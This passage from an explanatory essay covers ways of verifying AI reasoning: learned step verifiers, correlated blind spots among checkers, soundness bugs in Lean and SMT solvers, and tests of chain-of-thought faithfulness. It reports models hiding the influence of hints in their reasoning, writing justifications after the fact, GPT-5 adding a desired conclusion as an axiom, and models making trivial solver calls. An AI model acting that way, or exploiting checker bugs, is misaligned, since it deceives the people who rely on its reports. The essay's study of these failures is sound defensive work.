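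The researchers tested this by changing the verifier's internal state at the paragraph break just before each check, pushing it toward the states that had preceded correct rejections. The verifier then caught more errors but also rejected more good solutions. Pushing it the other way had the opposite effect. A verifier's written reasons are therefore weak evidence that it examined the step.

Someone also has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is right if the scores are accurate probabilities, each taking the earlier steps into account. The alternative is to use the lowest score. *MAPLE* (2026) does this for medical reasoning because one wrong step may invalidate the conclusion. The two rules can disagree:

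| Invented chain | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, each scoring 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Four steps scoring 0.99 and one scoring 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

In Lightman and colleagues' test, it made little difference whether the step scores were combined by taking their product (78.2%) or their minimum (77.6%). The choice matters more for a system with a fixed pass mark, because the minimum doesn't reflect how small doubts add up over many steps. The product does, but it is also lower when a model splits the same argument into more steps.

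### Results on mathematics

The standard test is ProcessBench, a set of solutions written by language models to problems from grade school to olympiad level. People marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution as correct, and the verifier has to do the same. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the main score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

A is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error, and B is the share of correct solutions it accepts. A verifier that accepts every solution gets 0% for A and so scores zero overall.

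*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a verifier that judges each step using the steps that follow it and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In their analysis, adding the later steps reduced the share of cases where the verifier identified the wrong step as the error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped marking useful detours as errors.

| Verifier | First error found, hardest set | Correct solutions accepted, hardest set | F1, average of four sets |
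|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B (labels from sampled endings) | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (Lightman and colleagues' human labels) | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
| GPRM 14B | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, a general OpenAI model from 2024 | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

The first two rows are consistent with the worry about sampled labels, although the underlying models also differ. In the last row, a small general model from two years earlier outperforms all the specialised verifiers, which weakens the case for them.

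ProcessBench scores also don't carry over well to harder material. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them requiring proofs. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. The open process reward model that did best on ProcessBench scored 78.3 there but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. Weak verifiers failed by approving nearly every step, as Ling and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model from ByteDance, accepted a general claim that the solution had established only for a single input.

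The models in that test are now more than a year old. Those that were better at solving such problems were generally better verifiers, and models have improved greatly at solving them since, so today's best models would probably score much higher.

### Verifiers for medicine and law

*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies the method to notes that a language model writes about patients. In one note on a neck strain, the model made up a plan for ibuprofen, an ice pack and a neck brace, and the verifier scored that step 0.0067 out of 1. The plan also omitted an MRI scan. Scoring the steps present can't reveal a missing one, so the verifier gives a separate score for completeness, which was 0.107 for this note. Legal and benefits decisions need a similar completeness check, because an overlooked exception is also a missing step.

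Other medical verifiers work on smaller units or bring in outside evidence. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) scores each sentence of a report, taking the earlier ones into account. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a score alone isn't enough in medicine and that a reliable verifier has to consult authoritative clinical evidence. In law, *LegalReasoner* (2025) scores each step for correctness, progress and potential, and keeps the lowest of the three so that a strong score can't hide a weak one.

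ProcessBench is entirely mathematical, so good scores on it are little evidence of how well a checker would work in any of these uses. Two benchmarks from spring 2026 go beyond mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers science and logic, and *MedPRMBench* (2026) covers medicine. In the medical benchmark, a step gets a plus only if it is both medically correct and logically sound. A doctor who sees a minus therefore can't tell from it whether to question the facts or the inference, a distinction that a solver-based report can make.

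Two competent doctors may disagree about whether a step is correct, so a verifier's error rate partly measures disagreement with whoever labelled the data.

### Looking for errors inside the model

All these verifiers read text. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, look instead at the computation that produced each step. Their work, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, uses Llama 3.1 8B and has four stages:

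1. They replace certain blocks of the model with "transcoders", trained substitutes that do nearly the same job using a small number of active features. People can often interpret a feature, for example as "multiplication".
2. For each step, they trace which words and features most influenced the output. The result is a network called an attribution graph.
3. They summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected.
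4. A standard statistical classifier learns from labelled examples which of these summaries go with wrong steps.

They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Task | AUROC | Best rival method | Right steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
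| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| True/false expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Grade-school word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The method beats the alternatives tested on every task, but these are measures such as the model's own confidence and don't include any process reward model. The results in the last column rule out practical use for now, because catching nearly all the errors on word problems means also sending four out of five correct steps for review. Zhao and colleagues also say the method requires too much computation to be a practical verifier.

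The signs of error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 45.8% on true/false expressions, slightly worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model using different computations for different kinds of reasoning, which therefore go wrong in different ways. They suggest that correct arithmetic leaves a very regular trace, so errors are easy to spot, which would explain the high score on that task. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy (90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on word problems). An office would therefore need to train its classifier on labelled errors from its own kind of case.

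One experiment went beyond correlation by changing the model's internal features. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched it off and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These results are good evidence about what caused those two mistakes, but they hardly amount to a general method of repair.

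### From reliable steps to reliable chains

A verifier that is right about most steps can still be a poor judge of a long chain. If it misjudges each step 2% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every step of a 20-step chain correctly only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

Now add a checker that misses 10% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. A single step can pass in two ways:

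- It is right and the checker accepts it: 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931.
- It is wrong and the checker misses it: 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002.

So a step passes with probability 0.933, and all 20 pass with probability 0.933²⁰, or about 25%. The probability that all 20 are right and pass is 0.931²⁰, or about 24%. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that about 96% of the chains that pass are error-free. Out of 1,000 chains, about 250 pass, of which 10 or 11 contain an error. About 430 error-free chains fail.

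| Change to the example | Chains that pass | Passed chains that are clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 96% |
| Checker misses 5% of wrong steps, not 10% | 24% | 98% |
| Checker rejects 1% of right steps, not 5% | 57% | 96% |
| Chain has 5 steps, not 20 | 71% | 99% |

Reducing false rejections more than doubles the number of chains that pass, but it doesn't make those chains more reliable. A team short of reviewers should probably reduce false rejections first.

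The calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent, that the checker is equally likely to miss any wrong step, and that its verdicts on different steps are independent. Real errors tend to cluster. In Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 got just over half its steps right, and 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. With about nine steps per solution, we would expect fewer than one entirely correct solution if errors were independent. Part of the clustering comes from the grading, which counted any step built on a mistake as wrong. This kind of clustering makes the 67% too pessimistic.

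Measuring whole chains avoids some of these assumptions. On the hardest ProcessBench set, GPRM found the first error in 72.5% of flawed solutions and accepted 78.3% of correct ones. If those rates applied to chains of which 67% are clean, about 61% would pass, and at least 85% of those would be clean. The 85% is a minimum because the verifier also rejects flawed chains when it flags the wrong step, and the 72.5% doesn't count those rejections.

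### When the model and the checker share blind spots

The dangerous assumption is that every wrong step is equally easy to catch. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models checked their own work. On average, they missed 64.5% of their errors, even though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Replacing the 10% miss rate in the 20-step example with 64.5% raises the pass rate to 32%, but only 76% of the passed chains are clean. That is nine percentage points above the original 67%, and nothing in the output shows that the check is working badly.

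Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this more broadly, on 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much more accurate a model's accepted answers were than its answers overall. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in a different family. Stronger models acting as checkers were more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family. Checking also helped most with mathematics and logic, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a learned verifier because a problem isn't mathematical.

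LawThinker uses the same model to reason and to verify, but gives the verifier a different prompt, which its developers say keeps it from inheriting the reasoner's assumptions. Tsui's finding partly supports this. But Lu and colleagues also gave each model a separate checking task, and checking still helped least when a model checked its own work, so a checker from a different model family is the safer choice.

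Adding more checks of the same kind helps less than people expect. Han works through a case where half the answers start out right, each check catches 70% of wrong answers on average, and no check ever rejects a right one:

| Checks an answer must pass | Right answers, if checks are independent | Right answers, if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
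| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The difference arises because the errors that survive the first check are the ones this kind of checker tends to miss, so the next check has a harder set to catch. Repetition also has a limit if the checker can never catch some errors. If 10% of the flawed 20-step chains contain only such errors, at most 95% of the passed chains can be clean, however many times the check is repeated.

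Real checkers also reject some correct steps. If five checkers each independently reject 5% of correct steps, and all five must accept every step, only about 4 of the 1,000 chains pass.

Mixing model families reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one English sentence follows from another, which is close to what a step checker does. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

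Newer models' errors may overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without the error rates. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors by either model, the errors of two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, rising to about 18% if each is wrong 30% of the time.

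Random audits do little about shared blind spots. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), auditing 40% of items at random reduced the lowest achievable error rate only from 0.25 to 0.22, because most audits fell on items the verifier could already judge. Using four verifiers with different blind spots, and letting any one of them reject an item, reduced the rate to 0.14.

### Is a measured error rate enough?

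Critics of learned verifiers object that one fallible model judging another guarantees nothing. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model predicts whether a step is right, whereas a program would check it, so a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Grading the Graders* (2026) adds that a verifier can't detect its own blind spots and that more data doesn't remove them.

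Defenders reply that assurance in most fields is based on measured failure rates, and that logic leaves too many cases unchecked. The solver results support the second point. VeriCoT passed few reasoning chains about tax, and language-model judges confirmed about twice as many correct answers as the strictest setting of Amazon's service, at nearly the same precision. A solver's guarantee is also less complete than critics imply, because in practice a fallible model writes the formulas it checks.

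The evidence on whether verifiers can be exploited is mixed. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model kept its accuracy while choosing among up to 1,860 solutions, whereas the outcome model got slightly worse on the easiest problems as the number of solutions grew. But they never trained the model that writes the solutions against the verifier, which would put much more pressure on the verifier. Solver-based checks can also be exploited, as the revised VeriCoT chains showed.

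Better procedures can also reduce the error rate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits checking between a component that proposes specific errors and another that judges whether each one is real. With the same model, AUROC was 0.90 for judging a proposed error and 0.68 for judging a whole solution. However, any error that the first component doesn't propose goes undetected.

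The defenders seem right that a measured rate can support a decision, but the fall from 78.3 to 37.3 between two mathematics benchmarks shows that a rate measured in one setting can be far off in another. Han argues that the test errors must come from the model whose work the checker will check, since invented errors may miss the shared blind spots. If 2% of steps are wrong, a team has to grade about 5,000 steps, or 250 chains, to find 100 real errors. If the checker misses 10 of those, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%, and the share of passing chains that are free of errors could be from about 93% to 98%. The team would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the checker.

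## Making sure the checker itself can be trusted

A learned verifier needs testing because it can be wrong about any step. Solvers and proof assistants are much more dependable, but they are still programs with bugs, and even one that works perfectly can return a proof that means nothing. Four conditions have to hold before "verified" is worth much:

1. **The solver or proof assistant is correct.** One bug can be enough for it to accept a false statement.
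2. **The premises can all be true together.** Anything follows from a contradiction, including the wrong decision.
3. **The conditions in the proved statement can occur.** Any claim about people who are both under 21 and over 30 is true, because there are no such people.
4. **The proof uses only assumptions that somebody has approved.** Otherwise a model can assume whatever it failed to prove.

### Bugs in solvers and proof assistants

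In July 2026 Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, only because of a bug in its kernel. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes the Lean developers' account. Lean lets users define new types of object, and some definitions have parameters that the rest of the definition never uses. In one kind of nested definition, the kernel dropped those parameters before checking them. A program could put a nonsensical expression there and use it to prove False, the statement that is never true. Three days after Kumar published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

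Users were unlikely to trigger this bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad expression. But the bug also got past comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, according to the release notice in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Kumar's file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a separately written kernel that had an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Learned verifiers from one model family similarly miss some of the same errors.

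Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes it as less serious, since an attacker needed a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and the bug did not affect comparator.

SMT solvers have such bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* traces one to a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver. The bug affected arithmetic on finite fields, which some cryptographic programs need. A benefits office that compares ages and incomes would not use that part of cvc5.

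When Schmalz (2012) asked on a mailing list whether any prover gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle, Paulson replied that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His observation probably still holds where people write the formulas in good faith. It is less reassuring when an AI model is rewarded for writing formulas that pass, because it may find a bug in the checker if it searches hard enough. Lean's manual now groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

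A program that has been proved correct can also run on faulty software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run.

### A certificate for three clauses

A certificate removes the need to trust the solver's answer. Suppose the benefit has one rule for students and another for everyone else. Charlie meets all the other conditions of both, but his file doesn't record whether he is a student. To test the step "Charlie qualifies", the solver receives three clauses, which are statements joined by "or":

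1. Charlie is a student, or he qualifies.
2. Charlie is not a student, or he qualifies.
3. Charlie does not qualify.

The first two are the rules, and the third is the denial of the step. The solver reports that they can't all be true, so the step follows. It also writes a certificate of two lines:

4. Charlie qualifies. (From 1 and 2.)
5. The empty clause. (From 3 and 4.)

The checking program needs only one rule. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its denial, the program may strike out that pair and join whatever is left. Clauses 1 and 2 contain "student" and its denial, so striking out that pair leaves "he qualifies", which becomes clause 4. Applying the rule to clauses 3 and 4 leaves a clause with no parts. A clause is true only if at least one of its parts is true, so this empty clause can't be true, and the original three must contradict each other.

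Suppose a bug makes the solver lose clause 2 but still report a contradiction. The checker can derive only "Charlie is a student" from clauses 1 and 3. It will correctly reject any certificate the solver writes, because Charlie could be a student who doesn't qualify.

On a real problem the solver may search through millions of combinations, but the checker only follows the lines it receives, so the checker can be short enough for a person to read in full. Certificates for arithmetic need a few more rules. For example, to show that Charlie is at most 18, one line would combine "his age is at most 18" with the denial, "his age is over 18", to get 18 < 18, which is impossible. If the solver finds that the formulas can all be true, the certificate is the set of values it found, and the checker substitutes them into the formulas.

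The checker must read the clauses from the system's own records, not from the solver's copy. Otherwise, a bug in how the solver reads its input could produce a valid certificate for a different question. Solvers differ in which kinds of reasoning they can certify, so a team should check this before choosing one. If no certificate is available, the team can run a second, independently written solver and send disagreements to a person, but this is a weaker substitute.

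In Lean, the proof is the certificate, and any kernel can recheck it. The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on proofs they must accept and proofs they must reject. One experimental kernel, *sonanoda*, accepted 100 of the 102 good proofs and rejected all 49 bad ones. Rejecting two good proofs is only a nuisance. Rejecting every bad proof is encouraging, but the tests cover only the ways of fooling a kernel that somebody has already thought of.

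### When one applicant makes the rules contradict each other

Suppose a rule book has two rules: a person under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, and a married person does not. Both can be true as long as no married person under 21 lives with a parent. But if Dana is 19, married and living with a parent, the rules contradict each other when she applies.

| Formulas given to the solver | Can they all be true? | What a careless system reports |
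|---|---|---|
| The two rules alone | Yes | The rule book is consistent |
| Rules, Dana's facts, "Dana does not qualify" | No | Proved: Dana qualifies |
| Rules, Dana's facts, "Dana qualifies" | No | Proved: Dana does not qualify |
| Rules and Dana's facts, nothing else | No | (It never asks) |

Dana's result depends on which query the program happens to run first. The same premises that yield both proofs would also prove that Dana is 70. Both proofs are valid and would come with a good certificate, so rechecking them doesn't help.

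The question in the last row tests for this, and the system has to ask it for every applicant. Ganguly and colleagues put it first in their definitions for Sequent-Prover. If the premises fail this test, the claim gets the status "inconsistent context", whatever the other tests would show. The system should repeat the test whenever it adds a premise. If the solver runs out of time, the case hasn't passed. When the premises are consistent, the solver can supply a situation in which they are all true. It is worth having someone look at a few of these situations, because an absurd one often points to a missing rule.

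A team can find many clashes before anyone applies. For each pair of rules with opposite conclusions, it uses the solver to check whether one person could meet the conditions of both. With 40 rules that approve and 30 that refuse, there are 1,200 pairs, which a computer can easily check. The solver would find Dana's situation, and the office could settle it in advance. Each applicant's file must still be tested, because a file can contain contradictory information.

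### Proofs about nobody

Suppose an office pays a supplement to applicants whose dependants are all under 21, and one applicant has no dependants. The condition is vacuously true, because there is no dependant aged 21 or over, so the solver will prove that the applicant should get the money. The formula may match the wording of the rule exactly, but whoever wrote the rule was almost certainly thinking of applicants with dependants.

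Other empty results come from the model that writes the formulas. It can run the solver on something trivial, get a result and then give an answer it reached some other way. Ganguly and colleagues designed Sequent-Prover's training data to discourage this. They had another model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, attempt each training problem several times with Z3, and then sorted the records automatically. A record counted as "gold" only if the answer was right, Z3 had returned a real result, and the formulas passed two screens:

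- **Triviality.** A set of formulas fails if it is empty, if it declares nothing and asserts at most one thing, if it asserts only literal truths or falsehoods such as 18 = 18, or if it is a stub of under 40 characters with at most one assertion.
- **Grounding.** At least a quarter of the distinct words in the problem, leaving out common ones, must appear somewhere in the formulas.

Of 14,307 records, 10,785 were gold and 2,995 were rejected, mostly for wrong, unfinished or malformed work. Another 464 were "silver", meaning that the answer was right but the formulas gave it little support. An infrastructure error made the remaining 63 unusable. About 4% of the usable records with right answers were therefore silver, and checking only the answers would not have caught them.

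Training on these records produced cleaner solver use at all three model sizes:

| Model size (parameters) | Solver calls that failed with an error | Solver calls that found a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.3% → 19.0% | 12.3% → 35.3% |
| 9 billion | 26.0% → 14.4% | 22.7% → 40.0% |
| 27 billion | 16.9% → 5.5% | 25.0% → 49.1% |

The last column matters because a solver proves a claim by finding that its denial contradicts the premises. But premises that contradict each other would also raise this figure, so some of the increase could in principle come from cases like Dana's.

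The screens seem to have done little for accuracy. On five hard benchmarks, the smallest model got 40.9% of problems right in all four attempts after training on fully screened records, and 40.3% when the triviality and grounding screens were left out. It got 12.6% after training on final answers alone. Most of the benefit apparently came from training on complete, successful work with the solver.

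Bad formulas can also pass the screens easily. Grounding only matches words, so "over 21" scores the same as "under 21". A rule for people who are both under 21 and over 30 uses enough of the right words to pass grounding, and it also passes the triviality screen. Ganguly and colleagues themselves call their criteria permissive.

Two solver tests catch much of what the screens miss. The first checks whether a requirement's condition can ever occur, as Hall and Eiers did for each dialysis requirement. For a decision about one applicant, the team should also check whether the condition holds only because a list is empty, as with the dependants. The second checks which formulas the certificate used. If it never used the denial of the claim, the premises contradict each other. If it used only the denial, the claim is empty because it is true whatever the premises are, like the formula about the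 mouse that VeriCoT passed. A certificate that uses both the denial and the premises can still come from contradictory premises, so this test doesn't replace the consistency test.

### Listing what a Lean proof assumes

An axiom is a statement that a proof assistant accepts without proof. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems it relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to read the list. The axioms propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound are standard in Lean's logic and harmless. The name sorryAx means part of the proof is missing. A name containing "_native" means Lean ran compiled code and accepted the result. Any other name is an axiom that the proof's author added.

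This command would have exposed GPT-5's habit, in the tests by Kim and colleagues, of adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. It also exposes a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is short enough to fit in a screenshot. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that Lean had two versions of a function for extracting part of a text. If someone asked for a part at an impossibly distant position, the logical definition returned nothing, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Together they "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's theorem. Lean's editor displayed its usual blue ticks, but the axiom list had a fourth entry with "_native" in its name.

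A clean list isn't sufficient. The July kernel bug gave a proof of False with no axioms at all, as Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844* records. Lean's manual therefore recommends stronger checks for less trusted proofs:

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | An earlier theorem may be unfinished or rest on an added axiom |
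| `#print axioms` | The full list of axioms | A program may have added theorems behind the kernel's back |
| lean4checker | The kernel accepts the stored proofs when it replays them | Someone may have forged the stored files |
| comparator, in its "paranoid" mode | The theorem matches a trusted copy, and several kernels accept the proof | All the kernels may share a bug, or the trusted copy may state the wrong theorem |

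Few people seem to run the stronger checks routinely. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. A few weeks later, a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, pointed out that nobody had yet tested that code systematically (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

An office that puts its rule book into Lean could write each rule as a named axiom. The axiom list for Charlie's approval would then include the rules it used, making an invented rule easy to spot. Lean doesn't search for a situation in which all the axioms are true, so the consistency test still needs a solver. Assumptions can also be in the theorem statement. When Kimina declared x to be a whole number with 3ˣ = 5, the contradiction was in the statement, so an axiom list wouldn't have shown it.

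### What happens when the statement is exact

Computer-checked proof has recently succeeded on a much larger scale than seemed possible a few years ago. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the company Theorem. This kind of verification used to cost too much for almost everyone, as Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

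The libraries already had tests that run them on generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements that cover every input up to 64 megabytes, not just the inputs tried. Claude proved the statements in the proof assistant Rocq, with about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

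These proofs extend only to 64 megabytes and apply only to code compiled for RISC-V processors, so a version compiled for another chip needs its own proof. They rule out memory errors but don't show that a library gives the right output. To show that, the researchers needed an exact description of the right output, which they had for the Linux kernel's version of zlib because a published standard defines the format.

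Mathematics has had a similar success with the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced a complete Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. One concerned a key result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) says that the theorem is true but the published proof was wrong, and the project's website (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*) says that the team had to prove it another way.

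A reader can rely on this result after reading the final statement and the definitions it uses and running the checks above, without reading all 43 million lines. The same goes for Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose final statement takes four lines. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that the proof's intermediate results don't always match the papers they come from. These mismatches don't affect the theorem, but they do mean that a checked proof is poor evidence for somebody else's written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make the same point about an OpenAI proof in fluid dynamics in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

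### Why decisions about people are harder

Writing the statement to be proved is the main difficulty. "This program never reads outside its own memory" means the same for all 123 libraries, and experts agreed on it long ago. A benefits office has to write its own statement from dozens of articles of law. Even programmers find this hard. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of programming tasks with reference specifications in Lean. They found that 80 of its 161 entries had arguably wrong specifications, all of which the benchmark's developers had accepted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the assumptions becomes the bottleneck.

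The facts behind a decision can also be wrong. A proof about a library starts from the compiled program itself, so there is no separate file that might describe it wrongly, but Charlie's approval starts from a birth year that somebody typed in. Mistakes about applicants are also harder to notice. A library with a memory error may crash and prompt an investigation, while an applicant who is wrongly refused may just go away.

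Some of the method carries over, because an office can prove exact statements about its rules as a whole, such as "No applicant is both approved and refused" and "Earning more never increases the payment." For a simple rule book, the pairwise test that found Dana's case would prove the first statement. Neither statement depends on what is in anyone's file, and each covers every possible applicant, as Anthropic's proofs cover every input up to their size limit. If a proof fails, the solver can often produce an example of a household for which the statement is false, and the office can correct the rules before such a household applies.

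## Testing whether the checked steps produced the decision

All the checks described so far compare a step with other statements, such as the rules, the case file or earlier steps. They don't test how the model reached its decision, so the version of Charlie's case in which his postcode determined the outcome would pass them all. A model can also accurately describe reasoning that is wrong.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose loan repayments would exceed 40% of monthly income. Amara earns $3,000 a month, and the system refuses her.

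| | The steps produced the refusal | Her postcode produced the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | Repayments would be $1,350, which is 45% of her income. The model worked this out and refused her because of it. | Repayments would be $1,350. The model refused her because of her postcode and wrote the 45% calculation afterwards. |
| An invalid step | Repayments would be $1,050, which is 35%. The model miscalculated this as 45% and refused her because of it. | Repayments would be $1,050. The model refused her because of her postcode and then miscalculated the share as 45%. |

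A step checker should catch both cases in the bottom row, but it can't distinguish the two in the top row because their written records are identical. The benchmark *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps written to justify an answer the model has already reached. To detect it, researchers change the question, the steps or the case and see whether the answer changes.

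### Adding a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added a bias to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that it influenced models whose written reasoning never mentioned it. The usual version has four stages:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
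4. Count how many of those chains disclose that the hint mattered.

For a lender, the hint could be a note in the file that the branch manager expects a refusal.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the figure at well under 20%, presumably because many individual hints had rates below these averages.

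Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning disclosed them in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with the size of the model. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the prompt added | Share of changed answers where the reasoning disclosed it |
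|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which reordered the answer choices, changed too few answers to be included. The models disclosed social pressure least often, so a lender's model might not disclose that the manager's note influenced its decision.

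These rates depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study, and Young thinks the reasons for the difference include plainer hints and a looser standard for disclosure. The rates also depend on the counting method. A second method, which accepted any chain containing certain key phrases, gave 97.3% for the professor's opinion instead of 53.9%, apparently because many chains mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer.

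The final answers mentioned the hint far less often than the reasoning before them. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A lender that saves only the final explanation therefore discards most of the evidence this test relies on.

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a loan system would normally read a file through a software tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test called FACE-Eval to see whether this difference matters. They gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics or other preferences. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or through a tool. Among the answers that matched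 the user's preference, they counted how often the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models recorded the decision to follow a preference less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a message, even with identical wording. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most seven points. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Gema and colleagues also calculate the share of all answers that follow a preference without recording the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, the share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%.

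### What the hint test can miss

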